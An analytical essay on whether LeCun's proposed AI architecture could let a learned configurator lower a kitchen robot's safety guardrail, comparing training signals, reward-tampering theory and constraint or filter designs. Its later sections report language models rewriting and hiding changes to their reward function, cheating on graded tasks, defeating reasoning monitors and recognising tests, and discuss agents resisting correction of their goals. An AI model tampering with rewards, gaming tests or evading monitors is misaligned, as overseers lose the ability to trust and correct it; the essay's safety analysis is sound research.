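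Aviation has settled roles. A passenger who is late for a meeting can ask the crew to hurry but can't change the engine limits, which the crew must also respect. LeCun's proposal doesn't yet define such roles, and its configurator could change the machine's priorities whenever a passenger asked it to hurry.

### Open development

LeCun clearly doesn't want one company to set the weights. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else." In the Digital Watch transcript, he says he expects AI assistants to supply almost everything people read and watch online. If those assistants come from a handful of companies on the US west coast or in China, he argues, other countries will see a threat to their culture and democracy. He wants people to have a choice of assistants with different biases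 and values, for the same reason that they need a varied press.

LeCun also argues that open systems are safer because more people examine them and fix their bugs, and because outside researchers can run and modify them to study their safety. TechCentral.ie reports that at the VivaTech fair in Paris, he called the closed nature of American AI models a fundamental flaw and summed up his view as "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) describes LeCun's involvement in Tapestry, a project in which a global consortium would train a shared model so that every nation could have its own advanced AI.

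These arguments are mostly about assistants and language models, but they apply to guardrails too. Openness makes fixed guardrails less of a problem. If a guardrail failed to recognise crawling toddlers, an outside researcher could find the error in the code and publish a correction without waiting for the manufacturer. But openness makes adjustable guardrails more of a problem, because anyone who runs their own copy has the same access as a designer and could rewrite the cost functions as well as the weights. The intrinsic cost would then be immutable only for people who chose not to change it.

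LeCun could fairly reply that closed development only reserves the power to set the weights for one company. Someone who tampers with their own robot mainly endangers the people around it, while a company's bad decision affects every customer. This is a good argument for letting outsiders inspect guardrails, but a weaker one for letting every owner change them, because other people near the robot, such as a child in the kitchen, didn't choose its settings.

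LeCun's wish for a variety of values doesn't conflict with shared safety rules. People can choose an assistant that reflects their own politics and still want every robot to avoid running people over. The difficult cases fall between personal values and shared safety rules. For example, families disagree about how much risk a child should face in a kitchen.

### An urgent meal

Suppose the kitchen robot has its original weights, with u at 2 for the guardrail and v at 1 for the task. A child is standing beside it, so it waits. The user calls from the next room that the guests have arrived and dinner is urgent.

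The configurator responds by raising v to 1.5. The ratio u/v falls from 2 to 1.33, below the threshold of 5/3, so the robot cuts. Any v above 1.2 would have been enough, so making dinner just over 20% more important cancels the guardrail's effect on the robot's choice. The user had no access to any weight but changed the robot's choice by influencing one of them. They didn't ask for less safety and may not know that the child is there.

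LeCun's comments on other failures suggest that he would blame the people who built or ran the robot. In AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, he discusses HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew because it believes they will interfere with the mission. He attributes HAL's behavior to pursuing an objective without constraints such as "don't kill people," rather than to evil. This diagnosis doesn't quite fit the kitchen case, because the designers did include a guardrail against using the knife, and its weight never changed.

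He also blamed people for the recent incidents with rogue AI agents. Forlini notes that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise called the hack of Hugging Face the "responsibility of OpenAI management." Responsibility is easier to assign there than in the kitchen, where the designer, the rental company and the user each contributed, because the agents were OpenAI's own.

The designer seems most responsible. The designer could have foreseen that urgency can outweigh the guardrail without knowing this particular family, because the arithmetic is the same in every kitchen. The designer could object that a larger margin might have stopped the robot from chopping vegetables even when it was alone, since the guardrail ignores who is nearby. That is a real constraint, but the designer chose that guardrail and let a shouted request change v without any check on what the change would do.

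The rental company shares the blame if it could have limited v and didn't, perhaps because customers like fast meals. If the designer gave it no way to limit v, it could have done little except refuse to rent the robot to families with small children.

The user is responsible only for what they could have foreseen. Few people would expect "dinner is urgent" to mean "take more risks with the knife." In the driving system described earlier, the language model similarly gave collision risk a lower score when the passenger was very late. A warning in the manual would shift some responsibility to the user but do little to protect the child. The user might also be a babysitter or a teenage brother, who has no authority to accept that risk for the child.

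To explain what happened, an investigator would need a record of v and of the request that raised it. The record would identify the request, but not who decided that such a request should have this effect. If the rental company had trained the configurator on customer ratings, thousands of impatient diners might have influenced how it responded.

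## Whether the system would lower its own guardrails

A configurator could learn to weaken a guardrail even if nobody asks it to hurry, if weak guardrails happened to score well during its training. LeCun doesn't say how the configurator would be trained. Some plausible methods would teach it to remove the kitchen robot's guardrail, and others would teach it to keep the guardrail.

### How the configurator could learn

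The caption of the main diagram in LeCun's 2022 paper comes closest to an answer. There, LeCun assumes that any module feeding into another can get the gradient of the cost with respect to its own output, which is how much the cost would change with a small change in that output. The configurator's output includes the cost weights, so on this assumption it could learn which changes to the weights make the cost smaller.

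LeCun doesn't say that the system should lower its own guardrails. When he lists the modules the gradient can pass back through, he "particularly" mentions the world model, the planner and perception, but not the configurator.

Readers of *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* disagreed about what LeCun had in mind. One thought it more natural for the modules to treat each other as black boxes that engineers could swap. Vendrov conceded that LeCun's paper never calls for end-to-end training, in which all the modules learn together from one objective, and corrected his post. But he still expected a phase in which the configurator, planner, cost and world model adapt to one another, because a configurator could hardly learn to adjust modules it treated as black boxes. That seems right, but it leaves open which objective the modules would adapt to.

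The kitchen robot can be used to compare the options. Cutting beside the child has a guardrail cost of 3 and a task cost of 4, and waiting has costs of 0 and 9. The planner cuts if u/v is below 5/3. Training the configurator means finding weights that lead to a good score, and a builder could choose the score in at least four ways:

| Training | What it scores | Weights it favours | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
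| Own-cost | The weighted total, with v fixed at 1 (lower is better) | u = 0 | cuts |
| Shared-budget | The weighted total, with u + v = 1 (lower is better) | u = 1, v = 0 | waits forever |
| Task-success | Whether dinner gets made | any u/v below 5/3 | cuts |
| Reference-cost | A fixed sum, 2 × guardrail cost + task cost (lower is better) | any u/v above 5/3 | waits |

### Own-cost training

This is the most literal use of LeCun's gradients. The planner always picks the cheaper plan, so with v at 1 the total is

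$$F(u) = \min(3u + 4,\; 9)$$

With u at 2, the robot waits and the reported total cost is 9. With u at 0, it cuts and the total falls to 4, but the guardrail cost before weighting rises from 0 to 3. No other value of u gives a lower total, because the guardrail's output is never negative, so a positive weight can only add to the sum.

Gradient training wouldn't necessarily get there from every starting point. While the robot waits, the guardrail's output is 0, so a small change in u makes no difference to the total and training leaves u alone. Below 5/3 the robot cuts, and the gradient with respect to u is 3, the guardrail's own output. Each training step then changes the weight by

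$$u \leftarrow \max(0,\; u - 3\eta)$$

where η is the step size. With η at 0.1, a weight of 1 reaches 0 in four steps. The guardrail therefore loses weight precisely when it registers danger. The robot has to work below 5/3 to chop anything when it is alone, so ordinary cooking would set this process going. What the configurator learned alone could then carry over to occasions when the child is there.

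The result also depends on the sign of the cost term. LeCun allows the intrinsic cost to be negative for pleasure. A configurator trained to minimize the system's own cost would raise the weight on a negative term without limit, since every increase lowers the total. A robot that found praise pleasant could end up planning almost entirely to get more of it.

If training could change v as well, it would set both weights to 0. Every plan would then have a cost of 0, and the planner would have no basis for choosing between them. A builder would notice that quickly. The problem would be harder to notice in a robot with only u at 0, because the robot would still deliver dinner on time.

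Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov's two-level agent, described earlier, does the opposite and raises its safety weight when it is over budget. A system that sets its own safety weights won't necessarily lower them, and the two update rules differ by little more than a plus or minus sign.

### Shared-budget training

An obvious fix is to make the weights sum to one, so that the configurator can't lower both. The cost of waiting is then 9(1 − u), and the cost of cutting is 3u + 4(1 − u) = 4 − u. Both fall as u rises, so training pushes u up from any starting point. At u = 5/8 both plans have a cost of 3.375, and above that the robot waits. At u = 1 the cost of waiting is zero, training stops, and the robot no longer picks up the knife.

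The child is safe only because of the particular numbers in this kitchen. The total is a weighted average, so training puts all the weight on whichever cost the planner can make smallest. Here that is the guardrail cost, which is 0 if the robot waits, while the task cost can't go below 4. In a kitchen with a hot stove, every plan might have a guardrail cost of at least 1. If the meal were also simple enough to get the task cost down to 0.5, the same training would put all the weight on the task and none on the guardrail.

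### Task-success training

A builder might score the configurator on whether dinner gets made instead of on the weighted cost. A rental company would have plenty of data for this. Every ratio below 5/3 scores equally well, so nothing pushes u to 0 in this one situation.

The pressure is stronger when conditions vary. Suppose that on a relaxed day the cost of waiting is only 5 instead of 9, but the company still counts a late dinner as a failure. The threshold that day is 1/3. A configurator that can't tell relaxed days from busy ones has to keep the ratio below 1/3 to succeed on both. If it can tell them apart, it can use a higher ratio on busy days, though still one at which the robot cuts.

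Accidents would count against the configurator if they prevented dinner, and the builder could also count any injury as a failure. But rare harms may never appear in training, while late dinners would appear every time the robot waited. If cutting beside a child caused an injury once in 10,000 meals, there would be about a 74% chance of no injuries in 3,000 such meals.

### Reference-cost training

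Here the designer fixes a weight of 2 on the guardrail cost and 1 on the task cost, and scores every plan by that weighted sum, whatever weights the configurator used to produce it. Waiting has the lower total, 9 compared with 10 for cutting, so the configurator learns to make the robot wait. It can still adjust the working weights. For instance, a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead may need a higher u to get a good result over the whole evening.

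LeCun writes that the agent's ultimate goal is to minimise the intrinsic cost "over the long run". This could mean the cost under whatever weights the configurator picks, which leads to own-cost training, or the cost under fixed weights, which leads to reference-cost training. The second reading fits better with his wish to prevent drift.

The guardrail stays in place, but the reference has become the robot's real objective. Anyone who can edit the reference can change what every future configurator learns. The reference also has the faults of any fixed ratio. If waiting had a cost of 20, the reference would be 20 for waiting and 10 for cutting, and the configurator would learn to let the robot cut beside the child. With the crude guardrail against all knife use, the configurator would also learn to leave the vegetables uncut when nobody is near. The reference therefore needs protection,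 but the designer has to get it right first.

### Current goals and future goals

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system has a drive to preserve its goals. A goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it, so the system has a reason not to change it. If this always held, a robot with a guardrail among its goals would keep the guardrail even if its designers did nothing to protect it.

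*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument and shows that it holds only under certain conditions. The agent in the paper can rewrite its utility function, the function that scores outcomes. In one example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move. The command makes its utility function return 1, the highest possible score, whatever happens on the board.

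Whether the agent should use the bug depends on which function it uses to score the future. If it uses the function it will have after the change, the command is optimal, because every future scores 1. If it uses its current function and correctly predicts how the change would affect its later moves, it should not use the bug, because its altered self would have no reason to win. An agent that uses its current function but overlooks the effect on its later behaviour is indifferent to the change, and may damage itself by accident.

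Own-cost training resembles the agent that uses its future function, because it scores new weights by the total those same weights produce. The resemblance is closest when training can change both u and v, because it then makes every outcome perfect by setting both to 0. Shared-budget training also favors weights that lower their own total, but its tighter limits rule out setting both u and v to 0, so the theorem doesn't apply to it as stated.

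Reference-cost training evaluates every choice of weights with the same fixed function, like the agent that judges by its current function. The theorem would lead us to expect a capable agent of this kind to protect the reference cost. It doesn't imply that the agent would protect the working weights, which may take any values that help minimize the reference cost.

Training for task success also uses a fixed standard, and Omohundro's argument applies equally to that standard, but the standard doesn't include the guardrail. A configurator that preserved the goal of getting dinner made would have no reason to preserve u.

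The theorems describe an agent that can make any change to itself at any time, knows what each change will do and chooses the best one. A configurator in training doesn't choose its own changes, since an outside procedure adjusts it after each score. Comparing the two still helps to identify which training signals are dangerous, but the theorems don't prove what a real training run would produce.

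Goal preservation also has a drawback. Everitt and colleagues note in the 2016 paper that an agent that preserves its goals will resist its designers if they discover the goals were wrong. If the designers decided that the reference should weight the guardrail at 4 instead of 2, a robot capable enough to foresee the change would have a reason to prevent it.

### Rocks, diamonds and the planner

A later analysis by some of the same researchers comes closer to LeCun's design, because the agent's goal is a weighted sum. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

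$$R = \theta_d \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_r \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The designers want diamonds, but the weights initially reward rocks. The agent can correct the weights by visiting the user's square. It can also step on a weight's own square, which flips that weight between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both weights to +1 and collect both rocks and diamonds. The paper calls this kind of interference with the process that produces the reward "reward tampering". It corresponds to own-cost training in LeCun's agent, which minimises a cost rather than maximising a reward.

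One remedy, which the paper credits to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the agent to score every simulated future with its current weights. LeCun's planner already does this, because the formula for F applies the same cost function to each predicted state. This is an advantage of his design, because even if own-cost training gave the configurator a harmful tendency, the planner would gain nothing within the period it simulates by getting the weights changed.

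Such a planner has a reason to keep its current weights if it foresees that new ones would make it act differently. In the grid, this agent avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. A planner that plans as though its present weights will govern all its later actions has no reason to influence them. In the grid, it doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds as intended.

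LeCun doesn't say whether his world model would learn to predict the configurator. If it did, a kitchen robot with u at 2 might stay out of earshot so that nobody could tell it dinner was urgent. This would protect the child from impatient diners, but it would also stop a parent from making the robot more careful.

These results depend on assumptions that Everitt and colleagues warn are easy to miss. One is that the weights have no direct effect on the world outside the agent. A light on the robot that displayed its guardrail weight would break this assumption. If the user let the robot keep the knife only while the light was green, the planner would have a reason to influence the weight so that the robot could keep the knife.

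LeCun's critic could also undo the planner's advantage. It estimates the intrinsic cost beyond the steps the planner simulates, and it learns from weighted costs in memory. Suppose the configurator usually lowers u from 2 to 1 when the user sounds impatient. Using the knife is then stored as a cost of 3 instead of 6. If the state description includes the user's mood, the critic will learn to predict lower costs when the user is impatient. The planner would then accept up to 3 units of extra cost to make the user impatient, perhaps by dawdling until the user complains. This follows from LeCun's equations, though no one has observed it. Storing the guardrail's unweighted output would remove the incentive and the errors from old weights discussed earlier.

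Everitt and colleagues describe another way to remove this incentive while still letting people change the weights. The agent uses the weights people would have chosen if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. The robot would gain nothing by dawdling, because it wouldn't have annoyed the user under that policy. But the robot would have to predict what people would have done, which may be difficult. It could also ignore a genuine correction if people wouldn't have made that correction under the harmless policy.

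### Is it still a utility maximiser?

In the discussion under Vendrov's post, one reader called the system a utility maximiser, an agent that always acts to make a single measure as large as possible, and said such agents are dangerous by default. Vendrov agreed about the danger but wasn't sure the label fit.

The readers' exchange about changing costs, described earlier, grew out of this dispute. An agent with shifting costs can violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which an agent's choices amount to maximising one utility function. One commenter replied that the agent still works out the best action at every moment and, citing work by the researcher Alex Turner, thought this alone would make it seek power.

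The analysis of reward tampering suggests that whether the agent is called a maximiser matters less than either side supposed. LeCun's agent is a series of maximisers, each with its own weights. Its planner maximises at every step, but has a reason to interfere with the configurator only if it takes its future weights into account. Even a planner that ignores them might seek other kinds of power. How much it gained would depend partly on how far ahead it planned, since a robot that plans ten seconds ahead has little use for influence over events next week.

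Vendrov doubted that builders could make sure such an agent had good intentions. His fallback was to test it in adversarial simulations and have a supervising process turn it off if its plans looked suspicious. Neither measure would require settling whether the agent was a utility maximiser.

### LeCun on the wish for control

LeCun has long rejected the idea that intelligent machines would want to take over. In a 2019 *Scientific American* article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that a wish to dominate doesn't come with intelligence. Humans have it because they evolved as social animals that competed for survival and status, and AI has no such history. According to a comment under Vendrov's post, LeCun cited the article that year in a Facebook debate with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others. The debate was about instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with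 very different goals would have the same reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching them off.

LeCun's argument is persuasive against the fear that a robot will rebel out of ambition. A kitchen robot has no concern for rivals or rank unless somebody builds it in.

The argument that the system would not want to lower its own guardrails doesn't answer the problem with own-cost or task-success training, because both can lower them without the system wanting anything. In own-cost training, the guardrail's weight, u, falls because the update rule subtracts a multiple of the guardrail's output from it, as a spreadsheet's optimiser would. In task-success training, low ratios of guardrail weight to task weight persist because they help the system complete tasks such as making dinner. The configurator doesn't need a concept of guardrails or of itself in either case.

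The argument also doesn't quite answer Omohundro's, which doesn't depend on machines inheriting a survival instinct, because preserving a goal is useful for achieving almost any goal. The better reply is that some planners, perhaps including LeCun's, don't account for changes to their own goals.

LeCun could give a stronger answer: builders choose the training signal, so they should choose a safe one. This fits his view that the recent rogue agents did what people had asked of them. Reference-cost training shows that the approach can work in a simple case. But it depends on builders being careful, and a rental company has commercial reasons to reward on-time dinners.

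One commenter understood LeCun to mean that engineers should add safeguards that let people recover when an AI behaves badly, since getting its values exactly right is hopeless. This is sensible for mistakes that show up early and do little harm. But if the system learns to give a guardrail less weight, the change may stay hidden until the weight is so low that, for example, a kitchen robot picks up a knife.

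### Experiments on models that tamper and cheat

Nobody appears to have tested a learned configurator. The closest evidence comes from language models that could alter their own reward or cheat on a graded task.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) reports an early experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that let it cheat in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the function that computed its reward. They had never trained it to change that function.

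The model rewrote its own reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 trials. Training the first model to stop flattering users made tampering much rarer but didn't eliminate it. Adding standard harmlessness training to the tasks made no significant difference.

The researchers made tampering likely by rewarding dishonesty, telling the model that it was in training and giving it a hidden place to plan. The result shows that a model that learns to game its rewards can go on to tamper with the reward function itself, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

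Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic grader scores a model on huge numbers of tasks. This is close to task-success training. If a task is faulty or impossible, cheating may be the only way for the model to get a good score, and training then reinforces the cheating.

Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested the effect in August 2026, according to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. They trained a version of the company's model Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. This version cheated and hacked its way through graded tasks, and the researchers collected dozens of examples. Elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, refusing to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly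 visible.

This suggests that bad training of a configurator might do damage only in certain contexts. A robot could be careful during a demonstration but careless whenever it recognised the kind of job that its training had scored. A safety inspection might also look enough like a scored job to bring out the bad behaviour. Testers would therefore have to try jobs that resemble the scored ones and jobs that don't.

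Widely used models also cheat, not only those that researchers have corrupted on purpose. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, measured this with a benchmark called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. The shortcuts include finding a hidden answer key and copying a competitor's work. None of them involves a model changing its own reward, so the figures are better evidence of the pressure to score well than of tampering. The gap between the best and worst models also suggests that developers' choices make a large difference. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's authors, said that simple instructions, such as telling a model to do its own work, sometimes help.

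A builder who monitors a configurator could also make the monitoring unreliable by training on its results. The blogger thezvi describes in *Gemini 4 Argon* how Google handles a similar risk with the model of that name. Google monitors the model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to its safety report, it avoids training against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, so that the monitoring keeps working. If training penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning, the model might learn to take them without mentioning them.

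Suppose the kitchen robot's builder uses task-success training but adds a heavy penalty whenever the configurator sets u below 2. The configurator can learn to raise v instead, and nothing will look wrong in the log of guardrail weights. It would be safer to use the log only for inspection and not for training. A builder who used reference-cost training would have the same reason to keep a second, independent measure of safety outside the training.

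Keeping monitors out of training doesn't make them reliable. thezvi considers Argon relatively well aligned on everyday measures. However, thezvi also reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. Argon also recognises tests much more often than earlier models, and it is unclear how much this affects the results.

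### From language models to a configurator

These models differ from LeCun's agent in how they use rewards and costs. A language model's reward is used in training. After training, the model doesn't add up guardrail costs before it acts, so editing a reward file changes its score but not necessarily its next action. In LeCun's agent, if the configurator lowers a guardrail's weight u, the planner uses the new weight in its next plan.

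In the 2024 experiment, the model also had to do something plainly improper to get at its reward, and it did so at a rate of only 0.14%. A configurator changes cost weights as part of its normal work, so that low rate offers little reassurance. On the other hand, a configurator that only outputs a few weights can't search a computer for the answer key, and it couldn't use many of the shortcuts in CheatBench.

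Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about cheating and about AI. thezvi quotes Argon's reasoning that if it hijacked a compiler, it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI" in a research paper. A robot trained mainly on video would probably not think of the hijack or the paper, so it would have less temptation to cheat but also less restraint.

The effect of the score should carry over to a configurator, because training strengthens whatever raises the score, whether the output is computer code or a set of cost weights. A small experiment could begin to show how strong this effect would be. Wang's simulated arena already has a planner, a learned world model and an adjustable safety weight λ. A researcher could add a small network that sets λ and train it with each of the four signals.

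Own-cost training should drive λ to 0. At that setting, about 26% of Wang's episodes ended in a collision. Task-success training might be safer in Wang's setup than in the kitchen, because a robot that hits an obstacle doesn't reach its goal. It would be more worrying in an arena where the robot could bump into something fragile and carry on.

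## Designs that keep guardrails out of the configurator's reach

A builder can limit what a configurator is able to change even without predicting what it will learn. The simplest way is to put a few lines of ordinary code between the configurator and the cost module. The configurator outputs u and v, and if u/v is below some minimum, the code raises u before the planner uses it.

### A minimum ratio

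With a minimum u/v of 2, the kitchen robot waits beside the child whether the configurator halves u or raises v to 1.5. The rule also excludes zero and negative guardrail weights. But the minimum stays the same however large the task cost is. If waiting had a cost of 90 instead of 9, perhaps because the configurator had given the critic a much stricter deadline, the robot would cut unless u/v exceeded 86/3, or about 28.7. At a cost of 900, the ratio would have to be almost 299. No single ratio suits every task. With the crude guardrail against all knife use, a ratio of 28.7 would stop the robot from chopping anything, even when alone.

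Mathematicians have worked out when a finite penalty does the job of a ban, and they call such a penalty exact. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves a version of this result. Put in terms of costs, the planner has to minimise a task cost T(x) while keeping a measure of danger G(x) at or below a limit b. The penalised version is

$$\min_x \; T(x) + \kappa \max(0,\; G(x) - b)$$

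where κ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose T and G are both convex (bowl-shaped, so that the planner can't get stuck in a separate dip) and at least one plan keeps G strictly below the limit. The penalised problem then has the same solutions as the ban whenever κ is greater than a number λ*, the constraint's multiplier. The multiplier is the rate at which the best possible task cost would fall if someone loosened the limit slightly. In other words, breaking the limit has to cost more than it gains.

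For example, a robot might carry soup at x metres per second, with a speed limit of 1 near people and a task cost of (3 − x)². At the limit, the task cost falls at a rate of 4 as speed increases, so λ* is 4. The table shows the speed the robot picks with a penalty proportional to the excess speed, as in the formula, and with one proportional to its square.

| Weight κ | Penalty on the excess | Penalty on the excess squared |
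|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

The squared penalty never quite enforces the limit, because it is almost flat for small violations. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties like this one typically need an infinite weight to match the constraint exactly. LeCun's planner follows gradients, so a builder might well prefer a smooth guardrail, but the robot would then always go slightly over the limit.

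A weight that is exact for one task may also be too small for the next. If the soup becomes twice as urgent, the task cost doubles, λ* rises to 8, and a robot with κ = 5 accelerates to 1.75 metres per second.

The kitchen robot chooses between two separate plans, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but similar reasoning does. If no unsafe plan can save more than M in task cost, and every unsafe plan adds at least m in guardrail cost, any ratio above M/m is enough to keep the robot from choosing an unsafe plan. A builder could limit M by capping the task cost. With a cap of 20 and m at 3, any ratio above 6.7 would keep the robot waiting, whatever deadline the configurator set. The robot would then treat a dinner five hours late as no worse than one that had just reached the cap, which seems a small drawback. The cap would also have to cover every other drive in the sum, such as the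 battery.

The lower bound m is harder to guarantee. A guardrail that rises gradually as the knife gets closer to the child adds almost nothing for a plan that is only just unsafe, so m is close to 0 and the required ratio has no limit. Making the guardrail jump to 3 at the boundary would fix this, but a jump gives a gradient-based planner no slope to follow.

Some problems have no adequate finite weight. *Exact Penalty Functions for Optimal Control Problems II* (2019) shows that in continuous-time control, penalties that add up the violation along a path can be exact only if a suitable multiplier exists, and sometimes none does. LeCun's planner works in discrete steps, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason not to assume that a large enough weight exists. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that the penalty needed depends on how the system moves, how much it discounts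 the future and how its rewards are shaped. A very large penalty can also make the calculation unstable or leave the agent exploring too little, so the paper, like Wang, favours the smallest sufficient weight. In LeCun's agent, that weight changes with every task.

### Taking the guardrail out of the sum

A hard constraint avoids the search for a weight. The planner minimises the task cost over only those plans in which the guardrail returns zero at every step:

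$$\min_a \; \sum_{t} TC(s[t]) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(s[t]) \le 0 \;\text{ for every } t$$

*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) treats such a constraint as an infinite penalty for leaving the permitted set. The kitchen robot therefore waits whether the penalty for delay is 9 or 9 million. Changing u or v, tightening the deadline or draining the battery does not change this.

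A strict priority order is similar to a hard constraint. The planner compares plans by guardrail cost first and uses task cost only to break ties. The two designs behave differently when every plan is unsafe. For example, the robot might be holding a pan of hot oil when a toddler grabs its arm. Moving might spill the oil, and standing still keeps it above the child. With a hard constraint, the planner has no acceptable plan, so the robot stops unless the builder has provided a better fallback. With a priority order, the planner picks the least dangerous plan. But a priority order also lets any difference in guardrail cost, however small, override the task. If a learned guardrail returned 0.001 for one plan and 0.002 for another, the robot's choice would depend on noise. A builder could treat all values below some tolerance as equal, but would then have to choose the tolerance.

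Researchers have used constraints in planners with learned world models for several years. An early example, *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), cites LeCun's 2022 proposal. At each step, its planner simulates many action sequences and predicts the reward and safety cost of each. If enough of them stay under a cost limit, it ranks those by reward. If too few do, it doesn't stop but ranks them all by safety cost and favours the least unsafe.

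On five simulated navigation tasks using camera images, one version of SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3% less safety cost. This version trains a policy inside the world model, using an adjustable weight on safety, and doesn't plan as it acts. The versions that plan while acting also came close to zero cost, and one earned more reward in a task with moving obstacles, but they had trouble finding an awkward manoeuvre for pushing a box. In all these tasks the robot could have avoided every hazard by not moving, a solution that earlier methods had often failed to learn.

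*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) replaces the fixed limit with a moving one. The planner predicts the cost of following a separately trained safe policy, and accepts only plans that look at least as safe and as rewarding as that policy's average. If no plan qualifies, it follows the safe policy. The researchers report near-zero violations on a range of simulated tasks. For an agent with a configurator, though, the moving limit is a weakness, because if the safe policy gets worse, its predicted cost rises and the planner accepts riskier plans even though nobody has changed a setting.

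Unlike these planners, the one in *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) allows for errors in its world model's predictions. Nath and colleagues train a JEPA of the LeWorldModel type and measure its prediction errors on held-out data. The planner then considers a region of states that could follow each action and requires every state in that region to be safe. It also has to stay among states similar to those in the data, which gives it less room to exploit the model's mistakes.

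The user chooses an acceptable failure probability for the whole plan, and the method divides it among the steps. If the user accepts a 5% chance of failure over ten steps, each step gets 0.5%. The error bound at that level is infinite with fewer than 199 held-out examples, so stronger guarantees need more data. Nath and colleagues tested the planner in simulation and on hardware, on tasks that included picking up objects and handling deformable ones. It was safer and reached its goals more often than the methods they compared it with.

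A hard constraint has no weight for the configurator to lower, but if the configurator can set the constraint's limit, it can loosen the guardrail just as easily. A hard constraint also depends on the same state description as a cost would, so it can't protect a child missing from that description. And it would prevent the four doses of painkiller only if somebody wrote a constraint on the daily total.

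The main drawback is that the robot never makes a trade-off, even a sensible one. If a child does her homework at the kitchen counter all evening, the robot doesn't make dinner. That is tolerable for a guardrail about knives, but it would be much worse for one as vague as empathy, since almost any plan upsets somebody slightly.

### A separate check on each action

Constraints inside the planner don't apply in reactive mode, because the planner isn't running, but a safety filter still applies. It sits between the agent and its motors, checks each proposed action, and either passes it or substitutes a safer one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* points out that such a filter can safeguard any task policy, so it would still check the movements of a robot that had learned to cut beside the child during a month of bad weights.

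A control barrier function is one kind of filter. It uses a function h that is positive in safe states and limits how fast h can shrink. If h is the distance between the knife and the child and can fall by at most half per step, the knife can go from 2 metres away to 1 metre and then to half a metre, but it can never reach her. The filter makes the smallest change to the planner's action that keeps h within this limit.

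Another kind of filter asks whether the agent could still avoid disaster if it started trying now. Cao and Bansal write this as

$$V(z_t) = \min\{\, l(z_t),\; \max_a V(z_{t+1}) \,\}$$

Here z is the world model's description of the state, l is the safety margin in that state (negative means failure), and V is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A robot moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and braking at 1 metre per second squared at most, needs 2 metres to stop. If the wall is 1.5 metres away, l is still 1.5 but V is −0.5, so it is already too late to avoid a collision. The filter therefore has to intervene well before l reaches zero. It leaves the agent's actions alone while V stays above a threshold, then takes over with the action it estimates to be safest.

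The protection depends on how good V is. In two simulated navigation tasks, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compared a valid filter, which checks by simulating what would happen next, with a learned approximation of V. The agent with the valid filter had no safety violations, even while learning, and earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered methods. The approximate filter reduced violations a good deal but didn't eliminate them.

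Kim and colleagues built a working check in the parking experiment with a tractor and trailer described earlier. They froze the trained world model so that nothing could alter it later. When they trained the added model that marks unsafe areas, they penalised missed hazards more heavily than false alarms.

They then compared predicted and actual motion at every point of each held-out drive, scaled each error by its typical size and kept the largest as that drive's score. The safety margin comes from ranking these scores: with 99 drives and an accepted failure rate of 10%, for instance, it would be based on the 90th smallest. The shield draws a tube of that width around each planned path, checks the tube for collisions, jackknifing and leaving the area, and keeps only as much of the plan as the vehicle can follow and still stop safely.

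The shield does this for every candidate during the search and again for the final plan. The second check matters because the planner averages its best candidates. If one safe path passes a post on the left and another passes it on the right, their average goes through the post.

In the two tasks without a trailer, the shielded planner parked successfully in 84.4% of runs with a car and 99.0% of runs in a photorealistic scene. Tests with parts removed showed that both the shield and the calibrated margin helped.

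The guarantee is narrower than these results. It covers only a plan that the vehicle carries out without replanning, and only the moments between blocks of actions. It assumes that a safe stop is available at the start, that the planner's chosen plans resemble the calibration drives, and that obstacles stay put while the plan runs. The last assumption holds for parked cars but not for children. A kitchen version would have to predict where a child could get to within the next second or two and treat that whole area as unsafe, which in a small kitchen might leave the robot nowhere to work.

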